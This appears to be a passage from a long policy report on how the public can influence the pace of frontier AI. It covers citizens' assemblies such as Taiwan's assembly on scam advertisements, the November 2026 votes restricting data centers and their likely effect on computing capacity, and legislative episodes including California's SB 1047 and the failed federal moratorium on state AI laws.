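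The authority that commissions an assembly should say beforehand what it will do with the result. It could promise to answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date, or to enact the recommendations unless the legislature votes otherwise. After Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, the country held a referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters agreed.

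### What Landemore and Tang propose

In their September 2026 essay, Landemore and Tang give an assembly the job of assuring rivals that everyone has slowed down. Landemore had set out a fuller design the month before in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, which proposes a global constitution for AI that would state what people want the technology to do and what it must never do.

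The process would begin in ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, each of which has roughly a billion users. The chatbots would ask people what they want from AI and who should govern it, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months, noting where regions differ. Participants from many countries would then discuss and correct the draft online, with AI systems facilitating. Over several years, local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly convened by the United Nations. That assembly could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

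This order is a compromise, made because AI is moving fast. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) had already argued for choosing citizens by lot. Landemore would still prefer to start with meetings in person, but she now doubts there is time and wants something in place in case the slower stages come too late.

She concedes that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that AI models distort what they summarize. *The Economist* compared the apparent values of 25 models with a survey of people in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and the models understated moral differences between societies. Using several models would create a record of where they differ, but a few companies would still control all of them.

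China is a more serious gap for anyone concerned about the race. OpenAI, Google and Meta don't offer these chatbots there, so the first draft would contain almost nothing from the country whose cooperation matters most to a global slowdown. Chinese companies could run their own consultation, but the US government would have as little reason to trust it as the Chinese government has to trust OpenAI's.

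The constitution would also have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments damage their reputations by ignoring. She adds that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to chips. The United States controls much of the chip supply, so the threat of losing chips would work poorly against an American government that stayed out. The proposal reaches level 1 on the Democracy Levels scale.

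It also has no rule about speed. In a podcast conversation with Frazier on *Scaling Laws*, Landemore (2026) again focused on who should decide what AI is for. That is a broader question than how fast to develop it, and people could agree on a list of forbidden uses without agreeing on when to train the next model.

Tang (2026) is more specific about pace in *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, comparing AI tools to vehicles ranging from bicycles to rockets. Tang says safe tools such as translation should keep accelerating, and computing power that would go into poorly understood systems should go to safe uses instead. An assembly could debate this distinction, but it is hard to apply to frontier models because the same model translates documents and finds security flaws.

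Other proposals would use institutions that already exist. *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), from the British campaign group Connected by Data, lists a commissioning body that would pay existing assemblies to take up AI, for example by asking a standing climate assembly about AI's environmental effects. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* proposes a permanent link between local deliberations and global AI meetings. In 2024 Landemore reported plans to launch a new, permanent global assembly at a UN summit that September, but organizers were still setting one up the following March.

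### Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements

The clearest case of an assembly on AI that led to a law comes from Taiwan. In 2024, fraudsters were running social media advertisements with fake AI-generated videos of famous people recommending investments. Tang, then the minister for digital affairs, says the ministry texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what people should do together, then chose a representative sample of 447 from those who replied. They met online in groups of about ten, and an idea advanced only if its supporter convinced the rest of the group.

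TAIDE, a Taiwanese AI model, combined the proposals from 44 rooms into one package. Tang says 85% of the members agreed with it and the other 15% said they could live with it. Tang also says the advertisements came under legal control two months later. The law itself took closer to four months, which is still fast. The assembly met in March, and the legislature passed its anti-fraud act in July.

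The success figures come from the person who organized the assembly. In one account, impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year, and in another, deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% during 2025. These figures measure different things, and some fraudsters may have moved to private messages. Most of any fall is also due to the law and its enforcement. The assembly contributed by finding a package that parties across the legislature would support.

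The members formally only gave advice, so the case also shows how much level 1 can achieve when a minister wants to act. The problem was unusually suitable because hardly anyone defends scam advertisements, platforms that sell advertising in Taiwan have to obey its laws, and no rival country gains if Taiwan gets rid of the scams. A limit on training frontier models would have none of these advantages.

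Taiwan later used the method for other AI risks. Tang says officials now convene the people harmed by each category of AI system. For the pace of frontier AI, that group would be nearly everyone in the world.

### Panels in Europe and North America

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI while it chaired the Council of the European Union. Sixty residents chosen by lot met over three weekends between February and April 2024 to discuss how the EU should approach the technology. They had little chance to influence the main decision, because negotiators had settled the EU's AI Act the previous December. The panel could still advise on how to apply the law and what to do next, but it had no power over either.

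The European Union has since held a larger panel. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 people from all 27 member states produced 23 recommendations over three months. The program covered AI along with social media, education, inequality, crisis preparedness and several other subjects, which left little time for each. The European Commission said the proposals would "inform" its work on democratic resilience, which corresponds to level 1.

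Canadian assemblies on online expression recommended a digital regulator, an ombudsperson and more transparency about automated decisions, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. A 2024 government bill would have created a similar regulator and ombudsperson, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

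California opened its exercise to every resident. In May, the state launched a round of Engaged California on how AI affects people's work, according to a conversation published by SayIt (2026), an archive of public discussions. Gardels, in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, compares the platform to the online deliberation that Landemore wants for the world. The state's Office of Data and Innovation runs it, so the results at least reach a government with power over some of the leading AI companies. But the round is about AI's effect on jobs and society, and a worker's request for retraining doesn't show whether that worker wants the next model delayed.

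### Exercises run by AI companies

Meta has run the largest deliberations. With Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, it brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Two later forums on generative AI each had more than 1,000 participants, according to Landemore, and covered what chatbots should tell users, how chatbots should handle cultural differences, and how long companies should keep data. Meta chose the questions and could ignore the answers, so Ovadya and colleagues place the AI forums at level 1.

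In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an American nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Participants proposed principles on Polis and voted on one another's, but didn't discuss them or hear from experts. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and trained a research model on the result.

Accounts differ on how much of the public's constitution Anthropic used in its released models. *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024), from the Collective Intelligence Project, says the version of Claude released that March "was based on the constitution we created". Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one of the clauses to train a model it released. The narrower claim is more credible because it specifies what Anthropic took, and because the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had reason to emphasize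 its own influence. The Collective Intelligence Project also reports that the research model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than a comparison model on all nine measures and was equally competent.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. A small internal team wrote it, with help from a few outside experts and Claude itself. The company had shown in 2025 that it could reach people quickly, when it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week how they used AI and what they hoped for. Those were one-to-one interviews with customers, closer to market research than to deliberation.

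OpenAI seemed interested in going further. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba asked Tang how much of AI policy a broader group of people could decide. OpenAI worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to rank the AI risks that most worried Americans. In 2023 it also funded ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to test methods of public input. Landemore, who advised that program, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

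None of these exercises gave the public a say in training schedules. Companies asked how their products should behave. Following a popular answer to that question costs them little and may improve sales, but following an answer about pace could be worth billions of dollars to a rival.

### Whether people reach considered views

The case for deliberation depends on whether people who start with little knowledge can learn enough to make a sensible choice. The best evidence comes from subjects other than AI. In 2019 more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing national policy in a deliberative poll called America in One Room. Among the Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to live in the country legally fell from 79% before the event to 40% afterwards. A comparison group that didn't attend changed far less, so the event probably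 caused most of the shift.

Participants may have changed their minds because they learned something or because they wanted to please the strangers at their table, so the change isn't necessarily an improvement. But its size suggests that many didn't hold their first opinion strongly, and the same may be true of opinions about the pace of AI.

The AI exercises provide less evidence. In Meta's 2023 forum, most participants accepted that chatbots could use past conversations or seem human as long as users knew about it. One would hope for such conditional answers from people who have weighed both sides, but the organizers had written the proposals that participants rated. Taiwan's 85% was measured at the end of the process, so it doesn't show how many members had changed their minds.

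People can probably do the same for the pace of AI, because the main choice is how much risk to accept for how much benefit, and the residents of Cambridge handled a comparable choice in 1976. This is an inference, but an organizer could test it by quizzing members on AI before and after the assembly, and by running two assemblies at once with different experts. If both groups learned a good deal and recommended similar limits, it would be hard to dismiss their recommendations as the product of ignorance or the choice of speakers.

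### How these exercises fail

Organizers can steer an assembly without lying, by choosing the question, the experts or the summary. The danger is greater for frontier AI because company employees know the most about the models. In Frazier's plan for a council of 100 citizens, government and industry experts would write the training materials, and a federal center for AI standards would vet them. The center would also assess the constitutions from which members choose. A government that wanted faster AI could influence the council at each of these steps.

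Few people accept an invitation to spend their weekends at an assembly, and those with young children or irregular shifts find it hardest to attend. Offering payment and childcare helps. Low take-up also means that the rest of the country may never hear of the assembly. Camden got over 1,200 residents, well under 1% of the borough's population, to answer its opening question, and then took the smaller group's ideas back to residents. A national assembly on AI would need something similar to persuade people who didn't take part.

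Governments often ignore the advice citizens give them. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without a filter", then rejected some and weakened others. When the 150 members graded his government's response in 2021, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. An assembly on the pace of AI would propose measures that cost companies more, and those companies can afford better lobbyists.

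The speed of AI is another difficulty. Ovadya and colleagues admit that democratic processes can be very slow, but think that better methods can make them faster. Officials in Cambridge, England, have already used AI to halve the time they needed to analyze replies to a consultation. The main delays, however, come from finding members and giving them time to learn. Software that simulates citizens would avoid both steps, but critics in the Canadian collection object that it replaces the people it is supposed to represent.

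A standing assembly would save more time because its members would already know the subject when a new model appeared and could meet within days. A third of them would be replaced every few months to keep the group from becoming insiders. DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies, suggests in *AI governance* that deliberation may be a way to slow things down on purpose, just enough to reach legitimate decisions, but this works only if the companies have to wait for the assembly's answer.

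The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* questions the emphasis on lotteries and deliberation. It argues that researchers should pay more attention to lasting democratic publics and how they shape collective behavior. A practical weakness of assemblies is that they disband, while a union, a party or a campaign group can still remind a minister of a promise a year later. Taiwan's assembly had a minister who wanted its advice. Without one, its 447 members would have needed organized allies to turn their package into law.

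## Votes on data centers and what they do to the pace of AI

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on data centers in about 40 local contests, and the industry lost all but one. Some commentators took the results as a verdict on AI itself. They may be right, depending on what voters were objecting to. The new limits will slow frontier AI only if they affect enough of the planned computing power.

### Why voters could reach data centers

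To build a data center, a company needs suitably zoned land, permits, a grid connection and, usually, a tax break that makes the site worthwhile. Local and state officials control much of this, and residents can vote them out. In many places, residents can also collect signatures to force a public vote on a zoning change or a new rule.

Virginia, which has about 600 data centers, had such disputes early. Klas's opinion column *NIMBYs are coming for the data centers AI needs* describes developers who got local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, so that residents and even some officials didn't know how much power and water a project would use. Voters in the town of Warrenton removed every council member who had supported an Amazon data center.

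Data centers are one of the few parts of the AI industry that people can see, so they give anyone uneasy about AI something specific to oppose.

### From zoning hearings to the Texas pause

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, found that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, then $98 billion between March and June 2025, more than five times as much per month. But only about half of the 17 projects in the second period were blocked outright. WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) also notes that construction was booming, which gave people more projects to oppose.

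The opposition began to affect elections that November, when Democrats won two seats on the Georgia commission that regulates the state's electric utility. One of the winners, Peter Hubbard, said data centers were voters' second-biggest concern, close behind affordability. The following spring, voters in Festus, Missouri, ousted every council member running for reelection who had backed a local data center project. The New Republic's *The AI Backlash Is an Opportunity for Democrats* reports that the project was going ahead anyway.

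Port Washington, Wisconsin, held one of the first ballot votes in April 2026. Two-thirds of its voters chose to make the city ask them before creating any special tax district worth more than $10 million, an incentive cities use to attract data centers. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on data centers, but the governor vetoed it. According to MultiState, which tracks state legislation, communities around the country then turned to ballot measures.

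Petitioners didn't always succeed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents couldn't force a vote on a tax incentive, according to *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. In Joplin, Missouri, petitioners collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. An attempt to ban large data centers throughout Ohio needed 413,487 signatures by July and didn't reach the 2026 ballot. Even so, more than 500 jurisdictions had approved bans or moratoriums before the midterms, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026).

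Opposition to data centers crossed party lines. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports that 65% of the 1,000 adults surveyed in August opposed data centers in their community, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. In May, Gallup had put local opposition at about seven in ten.

In 2025, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, called his state the "epicenter of AI development". In August 2026, with an election approaching, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centers. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the advocacy group Public Citizen then found the state was still issuing some. Texas shut down the automatic system that was issuing them. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the policy a pause "in name only". The episode is better evidence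 of a change in the politics than of a slowdown in construction, because the governor of the state with the most to gain from data centers had decided that defending them was too risky.

### What voters decided on 3 November

Writing for Ballotpedia's news site, Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 local measures in 10 states.

| Type of measure | Number | Where | Result |
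|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centers | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 | Approved |
| Ban with exceptions, usually for sites below an energy or water limit | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Ohio 1, Wisconsin 1 | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Ohio | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks | 1 | Ohio | Approved |
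| Advisory vote against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Advisory vote in favor of data centers | 7 | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 | Defeated |
| Rezoning, land use or project terms that would help developers | 6 | Ohio 5, Nevada 1 | Defeated |
| Extra review of industrial projects | 1 | North Dakota | Defeated |

Voters approved 27 measures against data centers and defeated 13 in favor of them. Nine of those 40 votes were advisory, and the other 31 have legal force.

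Most of the Ohio limits are on electricity use. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists seven cities that banned data centers drawing more than 25 megawatts and an eighth, Urbana, that set its limit at 7.5 megawatts. A 25-megawatt cap allows an ordinary data center but not the huge "hyperscale" campuses that AI companies want. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports criticism that such thresholds are hard to measure and rest on outdated figures. One Kansas measure limits water use instead, with a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons a day. Only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

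Few of the contests were close. In Ohio, the share voting against data centers ranged from 53% in Sprigg, which approved a zoning review, to 87% in two villages. Voters also recalled three city commissioners in Piqua and the mayor of Urbana. Across all the measures, 77% of voters took the restrictive side, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). These towns weren't a random sample, since more than half of the measures were citizen initiatives from places where opponents had already organized. But in NBC's national exit poll, a similar 76% of voters opposed a new data center in their community.

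The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Its voters rejected a measure that would have required public hearings before the town could approve large industrial projects, such as a 100-megawatt data center, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Some voters may have disliked the extra procedure without wanting a data center.

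A second, slightly larger tally comes from Redbud Consulting, a polling firm cited in the Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*. Redbud tracked 47 referendums in 12 states and found that the restrictive side had won 44 of the 45 with complete counts. Most of the difference between the tallies comes from Maine, where Redbud counted eight measures and Bonatesta four, and Kansas, where Redbud counted four and Bonatesta three. Both counted 21 in Ohio. The Associated Press' state figures don't quite add up, since they place 40 of the 47 referendums in four states, which leaves only seven for the other eight states.

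FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) wrongly describes Redbud Consulting's figure as 44 restrictions that voters "approved". Redbud's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts a "no" to a question favoring data centers as a vote to restrict them. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) also gives a total of 47, but for the whole year, including the six measures that voters decided before November, all of which went against data centers.

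### The races for governor and senator

Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Hinojosa beat Abbott in Texas after urging him to impose a moratorium on data centers until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governorship after calling for a statewide pause on data center construction, and Democrats took control of the utility commission for the first time since 1996.

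In Ohio's Senate race, Democrat Sherrod Brown defeated the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, 50% to 45.1%. Brown's advertisements called Husted "the face of data centers". In an internal memo, Republicans had described the issue as an anchor around Husted's neck and predicted that other politicians would avoid data centers if he lost. The new governor, Democrat Amy Acton, supports what she calls a conditional moratorium. According to UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes*, companies would have to pay all the utility costs and employ only union labor.

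It is less clear that data centers decided any of these races. Democrats won nearly everywhere that year, so Brown and Hinojosa would have benefited from the national swing whatever they said about data centers. Abbott had also changed sides before the vote, and in Wisconsin the Republican candidate pushed the eventual Democratic winner, David Crowley, toward a moratorium.

The best case that the issue helped Democrats comes from a survey described in The Conversation. People who opposed data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But voters who had turned against Trump over the economy might also have turned against the data centers he praised, and one survey can't show which view came first.

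In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major one, for the widely quoted total of 56%. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, replies that fewer than 1% of voters in an October poll by The New York Times and Siena named AI and data centers as their most important issue. Gallup found that the subject ranked tenth of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. These results are compatible because NBC let voters call any number of issues crucial. The Associated Press's survey of voters found that about a quarter considered AI data centers crucial, well below the shares for corruption and the cost of living.

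Trump was part of the choice for a majority of voters in the 2026 midterms. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes the Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters, in which about four in ten said they were voting to express opposition to Trump and nearly two in ten to support him. Aidan Yao, who works at the Amundi Investment Institute, told Reuters that voters seemed to have been passing judgment on AI more than on Trump, according to The Free Press Journal, but the survey is evidence against this.

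### Whether people were voting on the speed of AI

The local measures are better evidence of public opinion than the candidates' victories, because people voting on them were deciding about data centers and little else. But none of the measures mentioned AI training. They limited power, water and land use, so a 25-megawatt cap applies equally to a data center used to train chatbots and one used to store films.

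The August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. The most common reason was environmental damage (28%), followed by quality of life (15%), broad distrust of AI and its industry (13%) and utility bills (10%). Only the distrustful group, about one opponent in eight if the answers are typical, was mainly concerned with AI itself. One of its members wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which comes close to a view about speed, but people can also distrust an industry because of its wealth or political influence.

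Local grievances are enough to explain large majorities against data centers, even without concern about AI. Residential electricity prices had risen by more than 10% nationally since 2024 and by more than 20% in Ohio, according to Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are on the ballot in 10 states tomorrow* (2026). Fuel costs and aging equipment caused some of that increase, but the official monitor of the regional power market that includes Ohio named data centers as a main reason for higher charges. In Texas, ranchers worried about water, and the tax exemption for data centers was on track to cost $3.3 billion. A Marquette University poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centers, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

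Some evidence, though, suggests that people oppose data centers partly because of their views on AI, and not only because of water and noise. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centers, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. But the causation could also run the other way, since a noisy data center nearby could make people think worse of AI.

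Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor quoted in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), sees the votes as a tangible way to fight back against the tech industry. That is plausible for people who were angry at the companies and had nothing else to vote on. The votes would then be more a protest about who holds power than a judgment on how quickly models should improve.

The remedies politicians offered suggest that they saw the complaint as local. Acton wants companies to cover utility costs, and Crowley is considering rules to require disclosure of water and energy use and protect customers from higher bills. A developer could meet all these conditions and still train its next model on schedule. OpenAI evidently thought the problem was local too, because two days after the election it promised to pay the full cost of its data centers' electricity and infrastructure.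 If such promises win people over, bills were the main objection, but continued opposition to quiet data centers that cover these costs would strengthen the case that people object to AI more broadly.

The votes are good evidence that Americans don't want data centers near their homes, but weak evidence of what they think about the pace of frontier AI. The better evidence on pace comes from polls, which show that most people think AI is moving too fast.

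### How much computing power the votes affect

People could slow AI without meaning to by blocking the data centers it needs, but the local bans affect only a small part of what companies plan to build. Two of the affected projects have published costs: Amazon's $2 billion plan in Sunbury, Ohio, and a $6 billion plan in Wilmington, where voters reversed the rezoning of more than 500 acres. By comparison, the southern Ohio campus where OpenAI has secured 8 gigawatts may cost over $500 billion, or roughly $62 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the two projects' combined $8 billion would pay for about 0.13 gigawatts.

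The larger figure presumably includes chips, and the two smaller ones may not. If the same money therefore bought five times as much capacity, which is a generous assumption, the two projects would total about 0.65 gigawatts. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that data centers will use 11.8% of American electricity by 2030. If the country uses about 4,500 terawatt-hours that year, data centers will draw an average of about 60 gigawatts, and the two projects would be about 1% of that. Other towns blocked or deterred projects of unknown size, so the local measures might affect a few percent in all. This is a rough guess, but reaching 10% would take many more projects of this size.

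The bans also do little to stop projects already under way. State law often protects projects that have been approved, and WVXU expects those with permits or under construction in Ohio to go ahead largely as planned. None of Ohio's 21 measures covered the OpenAI campus, which is 320 times the size that a 25-megawatt limit would allow.

The governors matter far more. Texas alone accounts for about a quarter of the data center capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, according to an estimate by GLJ Research. The share of national capacity that a Texas moratorium would remove is

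s × (1 − p) × (1 − m)

where s is the state's share of the total, p is the part that already has its permits, and m is the part of the rest that companies manage to build elsewhere or after the moratorium ends, but still by 2030. With s at 25%, and with p and m both set at a half for illustration, the loss is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If no project had permits and none could move, it would be the full 25%.

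A loss of capacity is easier to judge when expressed as a delay. If capacity grows by a third each year, losing a quarter of it would set the industry back one year, because the remaining three-quarters would take a year to grow back to the original total. Losing 6% would set it back less than three months. The growth rate is an assumption, and faster growth would shorten both delays.

Frontier models would probably lose less time than that. Anthropic's recent speed-up, which METR studied, didn't come from faster growth in training compute. When computing power is scarce, the richest developers can also outbid everyone else for it. The National Law Review expects existing data centers to charge higher rents, and Cato worries that small and mid-sized businesses will struggle to find capacity. A shortage would therefore slow AI adoption before it slowed the best models. Frontier developers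 wouldn't be fully protected, because companies increasingly use AI agents to do research, and those agents need chips too.

The effect on the pace of AI would also take years to appear. Construction of OpenAI's Ohio campus was due to begin in 2026, with the first capacity in 2028. A site that loses its permit now would mostly have served models that companies train toward the end of the decade, and many other things may have changed the pace by then.

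Investors could react sooner. In the week of the election, the Nasdaq stock index fell to 11% below its record high. The Associated Press attributes the fall to fears that costlier borrowing would slow data center construction, and says the success of data center skeptics added to the market's difficulties. If lenders start to think voters might cancel any project, they will charge more to finance all of them, including those in states that had no vote.

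### Where the projects go instead

Morgan Stanley's analysts expect new state rules to divide the country into places that are open to data centers and places that aren't. Companies will find fewer welcoming towns in Republican states than they might expect, because a majority of voters opposed a local data center in red and blue states alike. Opposition was weaker in Wyoming, West Virginia, Louisiana and Mississippi. Moving delays a project, mainly because the new site has to wait for its own power supply, but a data center used to train models doesn't need to be near the people who will use them.

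A ban also does less to limit electricity bills if the data center moves elsewhere. Ohio shares its regional power market with New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Virginia, among other states, and demand in one part of the market can raise charges in another. A town that rejects a data center avoids its noise and water use, but residents may still help pay for the power supply of one in another state.

Some capacity could leave the country. Cato points to Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, though a project of that size would have been planned before the election. Soon after the vote, Trump threatened to penalize American companies that build data centers overseas. Such penalties would give companies more reason to accept American rules. Elon Musk responded that data centers in space, which wouldn't need local zoning approval, looked "pretty appealing".

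Training a model in Ohio rather than Wyoming or Malaysia makes little difference to the pace of frontier AI if the chips start running at about the same time. Local limits slow AI progress only if most of the alternative sites become unavailable at once. That is more likely than it was a year earlier, since 12 of the 34 winning candidates for governor supported data center bans or moratoriums, according to a Data Center Watch count reported by the Associated Press.

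The new governors take office in January 2027, and many will need legislators' help to make a pause last. Democrats won the Texas House, but the state's Senate remains Republican, as does Ohio's legislature. Republican lawmakers may still cooperate, since about half of their voters don't want a data center nearby. Local votes continue in the meantime, with Clarksville, Arkansas, due to vote on 1 December and Mandan, North Dakota, on 15 December.

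The largest test may come in Ohio, where Conserve Ohio, a coalition that helped towns draft their measures, is collecting signatures for a state constitutional amendment to ban the construction of large data centers. The 21 local votes left most of the state open to developers, but the amendment would apply statewide. Ohio has more than 200 data center projects planned or under construction.

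## How public pressure has put frontier AI on the agenda of governments

On 3 September 2026, Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to propose a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A British MP introduced a similar bill five days later. By the end of November, neither country had passed a law that slows the training of frontier models. Whether public pressure has worked therefore depends on whether success means getting bans proposed or getting laws passed.

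### Attention, bills and duties

Campaigners can get officials' attention, get a bill introduced, or change what developers must do. A week of bad news may be enough to get officials to hold hearings, give speeches and assign staff to a subject. Introducing a bill takes only one willing legislator. Placing a legal duty on developers is much harder, because in the United States it usually takes a majority of the House, 60 of 100 senators and the president's signature.

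Lawmakers can pay attention to AI and still do little about it, as the Senate has shown. In 2023 its majority leader, Chuck Schumer, organized nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums", where senators heard from technology executives and other guests. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall that the resulting report stressed funding for AI and included little about guardrails. Bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI and personal data stalled despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the talks. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy contributed, because neither the press nor the public learned enough to see why Congress should act.

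### How a subject reaches the agenda

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of why governments take up some subjects and ignore others. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington about health and transport over several years. He concluded that three processes run side by side, mostly independently of one another:

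- *Problems* come to officials' notice through statistics, complaints and sudden events such as a plane crash.
- *Proposals* circulate among specialists, often for years, before anyone powerful wants them.
- *Politics* changes with elections, interest groups and what politicians take to be the national mood.

A "policy window" opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics shifts. People whom Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs then try to present their favorite proposal as a solution to the current problem. Windows close quickly, so policy entrepreneurs usually miss their chance if their proposal isn't ready.

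Kingdon also distinguished the subjects officials are paying attention to from the shorter list of subjects they are about to decide on. In his account, the public can help push a subject onto the longer list, but specialists mostly write the policy options. If he is right, we should expect public alarm about AI to be followed by bills that somebody had already drafted, which may not address the public's concerns well.

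### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and to be able to shut them down. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and prominent scientists wrote in support. Both houses of the legislature passed it by wide margins in August. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter urging the governor to approve it, and so did many Hollywood actors.

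Google, Meta, OpenAI and many investors opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, as did several of the state's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security.

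Ordinary Californians had a small part in this. Polls commissioned by supporters found big majorities for the bill, while a California Chamber of Commerce poll, which described it as creating a new regulatory agency, found more opponents than supporters. Since wording had that much effect, most respondents had probably never heard of the bill. But general support for regulation was strong. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a list of surveys compiled by the advocacy group Public Citizen, includes a YouGov poll from the month of the veto in which 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up 15 points in a year.

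In Kingdon's terms, Wiener had a proposal and some favorable politics, but the problem he wanted to prevent had not yet happened. No AI accident of that kind existed for Newsom to explain away when he vetoed the bill. The subject stayed on the agenda after the veto. Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise the state, and exactly a year after the veto he signed Wiener's milder SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. The campaign had won attention and a bill in 2024, and in 2025 it won a legal duty to publish and report, but no requirement to go more slowly.

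### Ninety-nine votes to one

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill by a single vote that included a moratorium on state AI regulation. It would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the clause was there. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

Public Citizen lists a poll from that May in which nearly three in five likely voters opposed the moratorium, as did half of Republicans. Echelon Insights conducted it for the child-safety group Common Sense Media. But most of the visible pressure came from officials and people backed by organizations. State attorneys general and legislators from both parties wrote to Congress, as did 17 Republican governors. Child-safety groups campaigned against the clause, musicians in Tennessee worried that it would threaten a state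 law protecting their voices, and Amodei wrote in a newspaper article that the ten-year ban was too blunt.

The final count exaggerates how united the senators were, and a vote a day earlier might have been close. Ted Cruz had championed the moratorium and tried to save it with a five-year compromise. When Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee withdrew from that deal, the clause no longer had the votes, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The margin was so wide because senators did not want to be on record defending a clause that was going to fail.

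Public opinion probably still mattered, since senators could see that the clause would be unpopular and hard to explain. It also helped that opponents only had to block a proposal, which can fail in Congress at many points. That usually protects the AI industry from new rules, but in this case it protected the states.

Supporters of blocking state AI laws tried again that autumn, through the annual defense bill. In a November poll by YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies, 57% of voters opposed this and 19% were in favor. Congress left the clause out, the second time the public had helped to block such a statute. In December Trump pursued the same aim through an executive order, which did not need a vote in Congress.

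### The statement of October 2025

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it had "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. The scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, along with Prince Harry. According to Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, the political signatories ranged from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Tens of thousands of other people added their names online.

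In its 2023 letter, the institute had asked AI companies to pause voluntarily. The new statement addressed everyone and made public consent a condition for going ahead. No government adopted it, and no company stopped work because of it.

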